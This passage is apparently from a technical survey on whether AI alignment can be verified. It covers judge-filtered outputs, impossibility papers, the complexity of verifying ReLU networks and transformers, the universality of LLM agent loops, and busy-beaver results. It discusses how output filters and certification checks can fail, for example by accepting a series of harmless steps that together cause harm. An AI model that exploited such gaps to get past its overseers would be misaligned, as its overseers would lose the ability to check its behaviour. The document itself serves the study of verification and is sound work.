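The filtered system never returns an output that J rejects, whatever the weights or input length, because the filter checks only the current output. The method is well suited to learned programs because nobody has to understand M. However, it requires extra computation and loses some useful answers.

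The filter requires that M always halts, but an agent that calls a model repeatedly may never halt. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the process after a set number of steps. They also suggest an objective in which the penalty for running eventually exceeds any possible reward. But this objective would stop only a system that pursues it, and they warn that training may not produce such a system.

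Everything else depends on the judge, J, which must always finish, give verdicts that match human values, and accept at least one reply to every input. Melo and colleagues leave the definition of J open and stress that a decidable system is not necessarily aligned. J also judges outputs one at a time, so it could accept a series of individually harmless steps that together cause harm.

If M's output is a program for someone to run, Rice's theorem applies to the judge's task, so no J can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones. But the designers can choose which kind of mistake the system makes. If J accepts only the programs it can verify as harmless, it will reject some harmless programs but won't accept harmful ones.

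### The impossibility papers of 2026

Several papers from 2026 announce new impossibility results, and their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions. Sometimes the title shows the scope, as with *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026). In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable, but only for "sufficiently expressive" systems. Großmann uses such results to argue that alignment is unsolvable, but notes that they are about the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

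In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no verifier can be simultaneously sound (never approving a misaligned system), complete (approving every aligned system) and tractable (finishing in time polynomial in the system's size). Agarwal gives two theorems to support this.

One of them concerns computation. For architectures that can simulate any Turing machine, alignment is undecidable by Rice's theorem. Agarwal concedes that deployed language models can't do this, because they have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision. For ordinary networks, the theorem assumes the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP, and it rules out only a verifier that is both fast and correct for every network.

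The other theorem concerns evidence. Agarwal's example is a system with a single parameter θ that outputs 1 if its input x, a number between 0 and 1, is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Suppose a verifier tries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A system with θ = 0.04 and one with θ = 0.06 both output 1 every time, so the verifier cannot tell the aligned system from the misaligned one. More queries can narrow the range of θ values that the verifier cannot tell apart, but they cannot eliminate it.

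This proof assumes a *black-box* verifier, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs. A *white-box* verifier can also read the code or weights, and in this example it would only have to check whether θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal's definitions give the verifier the system itself, but the proof assumes the verifier can only query the system for outputs, and the theorem does not follow without that assumption.

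Agarwal's own experiment illustrates the difference. It uses a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere on a square of input values. The verifier, interval bound propagation, uses the weights to calculate bounds on each neuron's value. It certified regions of up to 49 per cent of the square, but none of 64 per cent or more. Each certificate covered infinitely many inputs in one calculation, which no set of queries could do. The method failed on larger regions because its bounds were too loose, although Agarwal takes the failure as confirmation of the theorem.

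An exact check of this network would be easy. Each hidden neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide the square into at most 529 pieces. The output is linear on each piece, so its lowest value on the square is at a corner of one of the pieces. Larger networks can have too many pieces to check this way, but the obstacle is then the amount of computation rather than a lack of evidence.

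*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that restricting AI to finite machines, as Melo and colleagues propose, does not avoid undecidability. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every logical sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. For any Turing machine, one can write a sentence that describes a complete halting run on a grid of times and tape squares. Some finite grid fits the description if and only if the machine halts, so an algorithm that decided truth in all finite structures would also solve the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita interprets these structures as possible hardware configurations.

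The conclusion depends on requiring a certificate to cover configurations of every size. The paper accepts that exhaustive search can settle the matter for any single configuration, and the same is true of all configurations up to a given size. It sets no size limit because a system might rebuild itself in forms nobody can foresee. Even without a limit, the theorem rules out only a method that works for all sentences. A particular sentence may still have a proof that covers every size, just as a proof that a sorting program is correct covers lists of every length.

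The second half of the paper is about self-modifying systems. Let Φ be a rule that turns the code of any program into the code of its next version. The paper assumes that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe before and after the change. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can then decide for every program whether Φ preserves its status as safe or unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita infers that even if we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether its next version will be. On this view, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

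The inference fails in the paper's own example, where a program counts as safe if it finishes on every input. Φ produces a version that can finish only on input 0, so every safe program becomes unsafe, and the answer for a program known to be safe is always "no". The problem in the theorem is undecidable only because we don't know whether the program is safe now.

The inference does hold for some other rules. For example, the new version could treat the old version's output on input 0 as the code of a program e, and finish on input y only if e has not halted within y steps. The new version is then safe exactly if e never halts. Since a safe old version can output any e, no algorithm can predict for every safe old version whether the new version will be safe.

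Other rules are harmless. A rule that adds 1 to every output changes the program's behaviour each time it is applied, but a program that finishes on every input will still do so after any number of updates. The paper excludes such rules by assuming that Φ makes some safe program unsafe, and its claim about lasting certificates depends on this assumption. A developer could instead choose a rule that installs a new version only after checking a proof that it is safe. Every version would then be safe if the first one was, but the system would have to reject improvements it could not prove safe.

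## Which kinds of neural network can be verified in principle, and at what cost?

For many neural network architectures, verification is decidable, though it often requires far too much computation to be practical. The amount of computation depends mainly on how long the inputs may be, how many digits the network's numbers can have, and whether its outputs feed back into its inputs.

### Feedforward networks

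A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers, so it always halts. A typical verification question is whether any input in a given range makes the output break a given rule. If the neurons use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, this question is decidable even when the range contains infinitely many real-valued inputs. As in Agarwal's small network, the output is a linear function of the input for any fixed pattern of neurons that are on (positive) or off. Linear programming, a fast standard method for systems of linear inequalities, then either finds a rule-breaking input or shows that the pattern allows none. A network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so we can check them all.

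For 300 neurons, 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and probably no method can avoid such growth in every case. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result that Großmann cites among the computational limits on alignment. Strictly speaking, the NP-complete task is to find an input that violates the property. This task is in NP because linear programming can quickly check any proposed on-off pattern.

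The task is among the hardest in NP because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the number of true parts in this clause is t = x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃. One neuron can compute

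max(0, 1 − t)

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such neuron for each clause, the neurons add up to 0 exactly when the formula is satisfied.

But the network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. Setting every variable to ½ gives t = 1.5 in every clause, so every formula would appear satisfiable. Two more neurons for each variable solve this problem by computing

x − max(0, 2x − 1)

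which is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that makes both totals zero then exists if and only if the formula is satisfiable. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network, even on those with a single hidden layer, would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, which most researchers believe to be impossible.

### What current tools can verify

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and tools can still solve many individual problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools gave the right answer on all of them, although 100 variables allow about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false values.

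Like the verifier in Agarwal's experiment, the best tools calculate bounds on each neuron's value. If the bounds show that a neuron is always on or always off, the tool doesn't need to consider the alternative. Otherwise it may split the problem into two cases and calculate tighter bounds for each. This continues until the bounds prove the property, a search finds a counterexample, or time runs out.

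One long-standing test uses 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Verifying their properties originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions with a time limit of about two minutes per question.

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties tested on it. Each property concerns small changes to the pixels of one photograph, so the proofs don't apply to other photographs. Another test covered every state that a control system could be in, rather than a small region around one example. Three tools settled all 12 questions in that test, but its networks had only two to six inputs and a few thousand weights.

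Verifiers are software and can have bugs. In the main part of the competition, the organisers penalised eight of the thirteen tools at least once for a wrong verdict or a missing counterexample. The winner was penalised once, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built with Claude in two months, had no penalties. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so a proof may not hold for inputs very close to a decision boundary.

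### Transformers with limited length or precision

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, holds a list of numbers for every token in a text. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted mixture of the information at other positions. The weights are usually computed from scores with a formula called softmax, which makes every weight positive. Theorists often replace softmax with hardmax, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring positions. Attention by itself does not account for word order, so most transformers also add a position signal, numbers that depend on where the token is.

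*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines how hard it is to decide whether an encoder accepts any text at all. The encoders in the paper read a whole text at once and either accept or reject it, as a spam filter does. Other verification problems involve this question. For example, we can show that a spam filter never accepts a message with a certain link by adding a check that the link is present and proving that the combined encoder accepts nothing.

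If texts can have at most n tokens, the question is decidable because there are finitely many texts. For sufficiently expressive encoders, the question is NP-complete if the size of the problem grows in proportion to n. If n is written in digits, a short problem can allow exponentially long texts, and the question is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME contains the problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in exponential time. The time hierarchy theorem implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the hardest problems in NEXPTIME, but for NP this is only a conjecture.

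Simpler transformers can also be hard to verify. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) shows that proving a transformer never gives a certain output is co-NP-complete, even if the model has only two attention layers, finite arithmetic and a limit on text length. Co-NP-completeness is the counterpart of NP-completeness for proving that no counterexample exists. The result holds even without ReLU layers, so attention alone can make verification hard.

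With fixed-width arithmetic, which stores every number in the same number of bits, it is decidable whether an encoder accepts at least one text, even with no limit on the text's length. A b-bit number has at most 2ᵇ possible values, so an encoder cannot distinguish all the parts of a very long text. Sälzer and colleagues prove that if the position signals repeat at regular intervals, we can cut stretches out of any sufficiently long accepted text and the encoder will still accept it. An encoder that accepts anything must therefore accept some text of at most exponential length, so a search can stop there, which puts the question in NEXPTIME. If the position signals can follow any pattern, the question is still decidable, but it is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NEXPTIME.

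Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, found that verifying unique-hard-attention transformers is even harder. In these transformers, each position takes information only from the position with the highest score, and a fixed rule chooses the leftmost or rightmost in a tie. Masking can also restrict attention to earlier positions. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts. In the worst case, these problems require exponential memory and, under standard assumptions, doubly exponential time. The result also holds for fixed-precision arithmetic.

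The proof relies on the fact that a small transformer can check a very long count. Suppose a text lists the binary numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, with a separator after each. At every separator, the transformer can use attention to find the nearest earlier separator and check that the number has increased by one. With n-bit numbers, it accepts only texts that contain 2ⁿ of them. If the text stacks such lists as rows, the transformer can compare neighbouring rows to check a much longer count, up to 2^(2ⁿ). The transformer's size grows only polynomially with n, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens. For n = 9 this is more than 10¹⁵⁴ tokens, so nobody could find an accepted text by testing.

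The encoders in the NEXPTIME result have no masking, so they cannot look up the nearest earlier match in this way. The problem is also in NEXPTIME when attention covers only earlier positions, provided that ties always go to the earliest match instead of the nearest.

Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time, can no longer match Turing machines at fixed precision and are easier to analyse. If such a network keeps D numbers of k bits each between tokens, it has at most 2^(kD) states. Its shortest accepted text therefore has at most that many tokens, because on a longer text the network would visit some state twice, and we could remove the tokens it read between those visits.

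### Transformers with growing precision

Verification becomes undecidable for encoders when their numbers can gain digits as the text gets longer. The proof by Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange uses a tiling puzzle. The task is to decide whether tiles from a given set can form a finite triangle that follows rules about which tiles may be neighbours and has a given first and last tile. No algorithm solves all such puzzles, because the rows can represent successive steps of a Turing machine.

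A text can describe the triangle row by row, with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. An encoder can work out each tile's row and column from its position signal. It then uses attention to look up the next tile in the text and the tile in the same column of the next row, which is r places later for a tile in row r. It accepts the text if every pair obeys the rules. The encoder therefore accepts some text if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

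The position signals in this proof grow polynomially with the text's length, so the number of bits needs to grow only logarithmically. The construction fails with fixed-width arithmetic because the signals eventually repeat or get stuck at a maximum value.

The tiling proof uses hardmax, and it left open whether softmax transformers have the same problem. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, showed that they do, even with two attention layers, no position signals and no masking. Such a transformer can respond only to how often each token occurs, but it can multiply these counts. Suppose a text of n tokens contains x copies of *a* and y copies of *b*. Averaging over all positions gives x/n. The network then keeps this value at every *b* and replaces it with 0 elsewhere, which a ReLU neuron can do by computing

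max(0, u − (1 − v))

where u is x/n and v is 1 at every *b* and 0 elsewhere. Averaging again gives xy/n².

A transformer can check whether the token counts in a text solve a polynomial equation. One built for x² − 2y² = 1 accepts a text with three *a*s and two *b*s, because 9 − 8 = 1. No algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a whole-number solution, a result that settled a problem posed by David Hilbert. So no algorithm can decide for every such transformer whether it accepts at least one text.

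Deployed transformers use fixed-width numbers, so these undecidability results do not apply to a single pass. The practical obstacle is the amount of computation verification requires. In one test at the 2026 competition, tools had to determine whether tiny changes to an image could change the label given by an image transformer with only about 70,000 weights. The competition's overall winner resolved 61.5 per cent of the 200 cases. Another tool reported proofs for all 200, but the test's designers had already removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that always output "verified" might have scored as well.

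Part of the difficulty is that softmax outputs are hard to bound tightly. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) calculates exact bounds for one version of the softmax step, and on small image classifiers it certified most of the inputs that a standard method could not. For language models, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a much narrower guarantee, which covers a small circuit for closing quotation marks in a modified model about the size of GPT-2, over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. Current language models are far larger, and no tool in the competition verified one.

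### Generating text with a fixed window

Without a length limit, a language model may never stop generating text. Some people argue that undecidability is still irrelevant because every real computer has finite memory.

Consider a model that always picks the token with the highest score and reads only the latest 1,000 tokens, so that older tokens are lost. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the number of possible windows is

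50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

Each new token depends only on the current window, so a run that returns to an earlier window repeats forever. The model must halt or begin to repeat within about 10^4,699 tokens, so its halting problem is decidable. The problem is still decidable if the software picks tokens with a pseudorandom generator, as long as we count the generator's state as part of the system's state.

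The finite-memory argument is therefore correct about decidability, but it doesn't provide a usable method. Checking every context window at a trillion tokens a second would take about 10^4,679 years, although some runs may repeat quickly and a proof about the weights might cover many windows at once. The diagonal argument about deadlines also still applies to systems with finite memory.

### Generation with growing memory

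The same kind of model can have unlimited memory if the text is arranged differently. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, treat the text as a queue. At each step, the model reads a few tokens at the front, its output is added to the end, and the reading window moves forward by one token. The model reads every token before the window passes it, so the text between the window and the end serves as memory. This memory stays the same size if every step adds one token, but if some steps add two, it can grow without limit and the system can simulate any Turing machine.

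The paper reduces a small universal Turing machine to 2,027 rules for what to add after reading a given pair of symbols, and finds a single prompt that makes Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly. Each step depends only on the prompt and two symbols, so if the model's output is deterministic, checking all 2,027 cases is enough to establish that it simulates the machine exactly. Even with every step known, no algorithm can decide for every starting text whether the run will halt.

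External memory can have the same effect. Schuurmans and colleagues describe an earlier result in which a language model simulated a universal machine by reading from and writing to an external memory. They consider this result weaker because ordinary software interpreted the model's outputs and so did part of the computation. That distinction matters little for predicting a deployed system, which includes the software.

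AI agents usually work in such a loop. Software runs the model, carries out the commands in its output, and adds the results to the model's next input. The commands may start an ordinary program or write files that the model can read much later. If storage is unlimited, the loop is universal as soon as the model can run any program in a general-purpose programming language. Real storage is finite, but one gigabyte has about 10^2,400,000,000 possible states.

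### Prompts as programs

In the Gemini experiment, the weights stayed the same and the text determined which computation the model ran. A prompt can therefore act as a program, and a model trained to follow instructions can receive hard cases as inputs even if training alone never produced one.

For example, a user could give an agent a list of rules and a starting text, and ask it to apply the rules to the text until a stop symbol appears and then delete a file. Such a prompt works like the program HaltHarm in the proof about the harming problem. If the agent follows the instructions accurately and has unlimited storage, no algorithm can decide for every such prompt whether the agent will delete the file.

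Restrictions on the surrounding software still work here. Designers can leave out any command that deletes files and add a step counter of the kind Melo and colleagues suggest. Neither guarantee requires predicting what the model will write.

### Complexity by architecture

The table starts with networks that read a single input of limited size and ends with systems whose memory can grow without limit.

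| Architecture | Idealisation | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward ReLU network | Exact arithmetic | Does any input in a given range break a rule? | NP-complete |
| Transformer with two attention layers | Limited text length, finite arithmetic | Does it avoid a given output on every text? | co-NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder with hardmax | At most n tokens | Does it accept any text? | NP-complete if the problem's size grows with n; NEXPTIME-complete if n is written in digits |
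| Recurrent network | D numbers of k bits, any text length | Does it accept any text? | Decidable, with at most 2^(kD) states |
| Transformer encoder with repeating position signals | Fixed-width arithmetic, any text length | Does it accept any text? | In NEXPTIME |
| Transformer encoder with arbitrary position signals | Fixed-width arithmetic, any text length | Does it accept any text? | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
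| Unique-hard-attention transformer | Fixed precision, any text length | Does it accept any text? Do two accept the same texts? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Transformer encoder with hardmax | Precision grows with text length | Does it accept any text? | Undecidable |
| Softmax transformer with two attention layers and no position signals | Precision grows with text length | Does it accept any text? | Undecidable |
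| Deterministic language model with a sliding window | 1,000-token window, 50,000-token vocabulary | Does it halt from a given starting text? | Decidable, with about 10^4,699 states |
| Language model with a text queue, external memory or an agent loop | Unlimited storage | Does it halt from a given starting text? | Undecidable |

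## Are hard-to-predict programs rare, and does training avoid them?

The undecidability and hardness results for neural networks are about worst cases. How much they matter in practice depends on how common hard cases are, both among all programs and among the programs that training tends to produce.

Some problems that are hard in the worst case are easy in practice. The simplex algorithm for linear programming takes exponential time on some specially constructed problems, but it is almost always fast in everyday use. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2007) describes a similar experience with undecidable problems in algebra, where researchers in the 1990s noticed that simple strategies often worked well. In the report, a set of inputs is *generic* if its share of all inputs up to size n approaches 1 as n grows. A problem is generically decidable if some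 algorithm answers correctly on a generic set and gives no answer elsewhere.

### Most machines fall off the tape

Halting is generically decidable for one common type of Turing machine. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, consider machines whose tape has a left end and continues forever to the right. Each machine has n states besides the halt state and starts at the left end of a tape full of zeros. Its table has 2n entries, one for each combination of state and symbol (0 or 1). Each entry gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state, which allows 4(n + 1) possibilities, so there are (4(n + 1))²ⁿ such machines. A machine that tries to move left from the first square falls off the tape, which ends its run but does not count as halting.

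The method for predicting a machine p is very simple:

```
run p until it halts, falls off, or enters a state a second time
if it halted:    answer "halts"
if it fell off:  answer "does not halt"
otherwise:       answer "don't know"
```

This takes at most n steps and never gives a wrong answer. It nearly always gives an answer, which we can show by choosing each table entry at random when the machine first needs it. As long as the machine keeps entering new states, every entry is a new random choice, so the machine moves left or right with equal probability. Half of all machines fall off on their first step. The others continue at random, and a theorem of George Pólya's implies that such a walk eventually returns to its starting point and falls off with probability 1. We can therefore choose k so that almost every walk falls off within k steps, and then choose a number of states so large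 that few machines repeat a state within those k steps.

The share of undecided machines shrinks slowly as the number of states, n, grows. A walk is still on the tape after k steps with probability about √(2/πk), and a random machine typically repeats a state after roughly √n steps. The undecided share is therefore about 0.8 × n^(−1/4), so the method can decide 99 per cent of machines only once they have nearly fifty million states.

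The proof relies on the machine's head falling off the left end of the tape, so it fails if the tape is infinite in both directions. Hamkins and Miasnikov found this dependence on the model unsatisfactory. For two-way tapes, they could show only that an easy method handles about 13.5 per cent of machines, those with no table entry that leads to the halt state. Bienvenu and colleagues still listed the two-way case as open in 2015.

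### Stronger notions of "almost all"

A stricter standard requires the share of exceptions to shrink faster than 1/nᵏ for every k. Gilman and colleagues call a set that meets it *strongly generic*. In *Generic complexity of undecidable problems*, Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008) showed that halting is undecidable on every strongly generic set and proved a counterpart of Rice's theorem for such sets.

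The reason is that every machine has many copies. Take a machine M with m states and add n − m states that it never enters. The table entries for the new states can be anything, so the only requirement is that 2m entries match M's. The copies therefore make up

1 / (4(n + 1))²ᵐ

of all machines with n states. This share is tiny, but it shrinks only like a power of n. If a method's undecided share shrank faster than every power of n, the method would have to give an answer for at least one copy of M once n was large enough. We could then find out whether M halts by trying the method on larger and larger copies, which would solve the halting problem. This argument works for both kinds of tape.

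Rybalov (2017) went further in *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines* by considering only normalised machines, in which the first lines of the table may not refer to states with high numbers. Every Turing machine has a normalised equivalent, so the restriction does not reduce what can be computed. No algorithm decides halting on any generic set of normalised machines, whichever tape they use. When the limit on each line does not depend on n, this is because the first m lines have a fixed number of possibilities, so the copies of M keep a fixed share of all the normalised machines however large n becomes.

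"Almost all programs" therefore has no meaning until someone chooses how to count programs. Valmari's invented language SpaciousC++ runs a program as ordinary C++ if its first half is all spaces, and otherwise halts at once. It can express anything C++ can, yet almost all of its programs halt for this trivial reason. Valmari calls this "an anomaly stealing the result", and says the same of machines that fall off their tape.

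Astor (2014), in *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness*, shows that if an algorithm can settle at least one infinite list of cases of a problem, some computable renumbering of the cases makes the problem generically decidable. Astor therefore proposes definitions of "almost all" that must hold under every computable renumbering. Under all of these definitions, halting and every other non-trivial semantic property remain undecidable.

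### Testers that may be wrong

Bienvenu and colleagues avoid artificial languages by considering only those whose programs are about as short as possible. They let a tester give a wrong answer or no answer, and count both as errors. Each tester's error rate then stays above some positive number, which depends on the tester, for all sufficiently large program lengths. There is also a positive number, the same for all testers, that every tester's error rate reaches at infinitely many lengths. These results hold even if testers can toss coins.

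The proof again uses K, the number of programs of up to n bits that halt, which no program much shorter than n bits can print. Suppose that a tester gives a wrong answer or no answer on at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ of the programs of up to n bits. We can run it on all of them until at most that many are unanswered, then count the "halts" verdicts. The count differs from K by at most a small multiple of 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ, so about n − d bits are enough to correct it. The tester and this correction would together describe K in about n − d bits, plus the fixed length of the tester and a few bits for d itself. Since this description cannot be much shorter than n bits, d cannot exceed some constant, and the share of errors cannot approach zero.

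For any error rate above zero, some tester achieves that rate at infinitely many program lengths. The tester has a good built-in estimate of the largest share of halting programs that keeps recurring as length increases. At suitable lengths, it runs all the programs until nearly that share has halted, then answers "runs forever" for the rest.

These lower limits can be extremely small. Valmari proved that every tester that may answer "don't know" must do so on a non-vanishing share of cases, where each case is a C++ program without comments and its input file. But the proof guarantees only a share of 256^−(s+1), where s is the size in bytes of a program built around the tester. If s is 1,000, this share is about 10^−2,411, so a tester could satisfy the theorem and still never be given a hard case in practice.

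### How small a hard program can be

Shares of all long programs are also a poor guide to which programs people will meet, because nobody writes software by choosing characters at random. Looking for the smallest hard programs is another way to judge how exotic they are. In 1962 Tibor Radó defined the busy beaver number S(n) as the largest number of steps that any n-state machine can run before halting, starting from an empty two-way tape with two symbols. Anyone who knows S(n) can decide halting for every n-state machine by running it for S(n) steps. In practice, finding S(n) means proving, for every n-state machine, either that it halts or that it never will.

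This work is complete for five-state machines. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, a paper by a large online collaboration, proves that S(5) = 47,176,870. The collaborators listed 181,385,789 machines, determined whether each one halts, and checked the proof in Coq, a proof assistant. S(5) was the first new busy beaver value determined in more than 40 years.

Six states are much harder. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the value was still unknown in November 2026, and finding it requires the solution of a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, a famous question about a simple rule applied over and over to whole numbers. The machine responsible, Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and keeps multiplying by 3/2, rounding down:

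8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, …

Antihydra's entire table has twelve entries and fits in 58 bits. The machine halts if it has ever used more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, halting soon becomes overwhelmingly unlikely. Almost anyone would bet that Antihydra runs forever, but nobody knew how to prove it.

Some six-state machines run for an extremely long time before halting. The current record holder, found in June 2025, runs for more steps than the last of three numbers. The first is a tower of eight tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on), the second is a tower of tens whose height is the first number, and the third is a tower of tens whose height is the second.

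Few six-state machines are still undecided. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly report *TMBR* (2026) counted 1,314 in January 2026, and the February report announced another large reduction. In October the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026) that researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge had built a system around the language model Gemini to study such machines. The system looked for patterns in simulations, proposed rules that cover many steps at once, and proved them in the proof assistant Lean. It found previously undocumented rules for 11 machines, but it is still unknown whether those machines halt.

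We may not know whether a particular six-state machine halts only because nobody has found the right proof. For some larger machines, the standard axioms of mathematics provably cannot settle the question. For example, a program can list everything that follows from the axioms of set theory and halt if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms cannot prove this. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presents the first explicit machine that set theory cannot prove halts or runs forever. It has 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records later reductions by others. The number was 432 in August 2025 and fell four times in October 2026, reaching 215 on 21 October. ChatGPT or Claude helped with the last three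 reductions or with their formal proofs. A table for 215 states fits in about 525 bytes, which is shorter than this paragraph.

Hard-to-predict programs can be short and simple, and a neural network with a billion weights is large enough to implement many of them. So if trained networks are easier to predict than programs in general, it must be because of how training selects them.

### The bias towards simple functions

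There is evidence that neural networks favour simple functions even before training. In a 2018 paper, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues set the weights of a small network at random ten billion times and recorded which function it computed each time. The network reads seven bits and outputs one, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions of this kind. Some functions appeared very often, whereas almost certainly none would have appeared twice if all were equally likely. The frequent functions were mostly those whose list of 128 outputs has a short description, such as "always 0" or a simple repeating pattern.

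The tendency of training to find simple functions is called simplicity bias. It arises because many settings of the weights produce the same simple function, while a complicated function requires a more exact setting. If the chance of training finding a function is roughly proportional to the number of settings that produce it, then training will usually find a simple function among those that fit the data. This would help explain why networks often perform well on inputs not in their training data.

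Simplicity bias helps more with estimating average-case behavior than with verifying behavior on all inputs, because a function with a simple overall pattern can still have a few exceptions that verification has to find. Training also avoids complicated functions only when a simple one fits the data well enough. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image classifiers can learn completely random labels for their training images, which no simple function fits.

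The seven-bit experiment also measured the simplicity of a finite list of outputs, which is different from the shortness of a program. Antihydra is a very short program, but that doesn't make its long-run behaviour easy to predict. A language model that runs in a loop may also behave in complicated ways over many steps, even if the rule for each step is simple.

### Programs that tolerate errors

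Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, study a preference among programs, even ones that give the same outputs. They first place the codes of Turing machines in a continuous space by replacing each entry in a machine's table with a probability distribution over possible entries, so that a universal machine running the code can misread it. Ordinary machines are the points where no misreading occurs. A small move away from such a point introduces a small chance of error, much as a small change to a network's weights slightly alters its calculation.

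Two machines can both give the right output on every training input, so a learner that uses only outputs has no basis for choosing between them. But one may give wrong outputs after the slightest misreading, while the other usually still gives the right ones. Murfet and Troiani measure this difference with the *learning coefficient* λ, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. The more slowly the error grows around a solution, the smaller its λ.

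They then consider Bayesian learning, which starts with a probability for every region of the space and updates it after each example. After n examples, the probability near a correct machine is roughly proportional to

n^(−λ)

so between two correct machines with λ = 2 and λ = 3, the learner favours the first by a factor of about n. After a thousand examples, it is about a thousand times as probable. A machine that corrects its own errors while running tends to have a low λ, because a single misreading does no damage.

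The worked example is a machine that accepts strings of As and Bs that contain an A. It runs for two steps on each of the six possible strings of one or two letters. The probabilities in its table can change in 30 independent directions. To a second-order approximation, 24 of these have no effect on the error. In two others, changes to different parts of the table cancel out, so only four directions affect the error.

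Murfet and Troiani suggest that the same geometry may reveal the internal structure of neural networks, but their theorems are about ideal Bayesian learning with many examples. Gradient descent follows a single path through the weights and may not end where the Bayesian probability is highest. They also note that even for the Bayesian learner, a wrong machine with a low λ can be more probable than a correct one until there are enough examples.

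A machine that tolerates errors can still behave unpredictably on new inputs. If the training inputs never make a machine read some entry in its table, changing that entry does not affect the training loss, so the entry adds to the flat directions and helps to keep λ low. But the entry may determine what the machine does on other inputs. Error correction also does not make the underlying computation easier to predict, so working out whether an error-correcting version of Antihydra halts would be the same problem as working out whether the original does.

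### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, expects trained systems to be unpredictable in a deeper sense. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less work than running it step by step. His best-known example, from *A New Kind of Science* (2002), is a row of black and white cells called rule 30. At each step, a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the rule is

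new = left XOR (centre OR right)

where OR gives 1 if at least one value is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. Starting from a single black cell, the middle column looks like a random sequence. Wolfram argues that irreducibility is normal among programs whose behaviour isn't obviously simple, however short the programs are. This is much stronger than the time hierarchy theorem, which guarantees only that some programs have no shortcut, and it is extremely difficult to prove for a natural example. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for showing whether the middle column of rule 30 has a shortcut.

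In a 2024 essay on machine learning, Wolfram applied this to training. He used random mutations to train simple grids of cells, for example to produce a pattern that dies out after a set number of steps. The mutations often found solutions, but he could see no explanation for how they worked. He compared training to building a wall from irregular stones, because it finds pieces of irreducible computation that happen to fit together rather than designing a mechanism. On this view, we should not expect a short account of what a trained network does.

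Simplicity bias does not refute this, because rule 30 is simple to describe. But Wolfram's experiments show only that training can find solutions that look inexplicable in systems where such behaviour is common. They don't show that every successful network is irreducible. A person's failure to see an explanation is also weak evidence that none exists.

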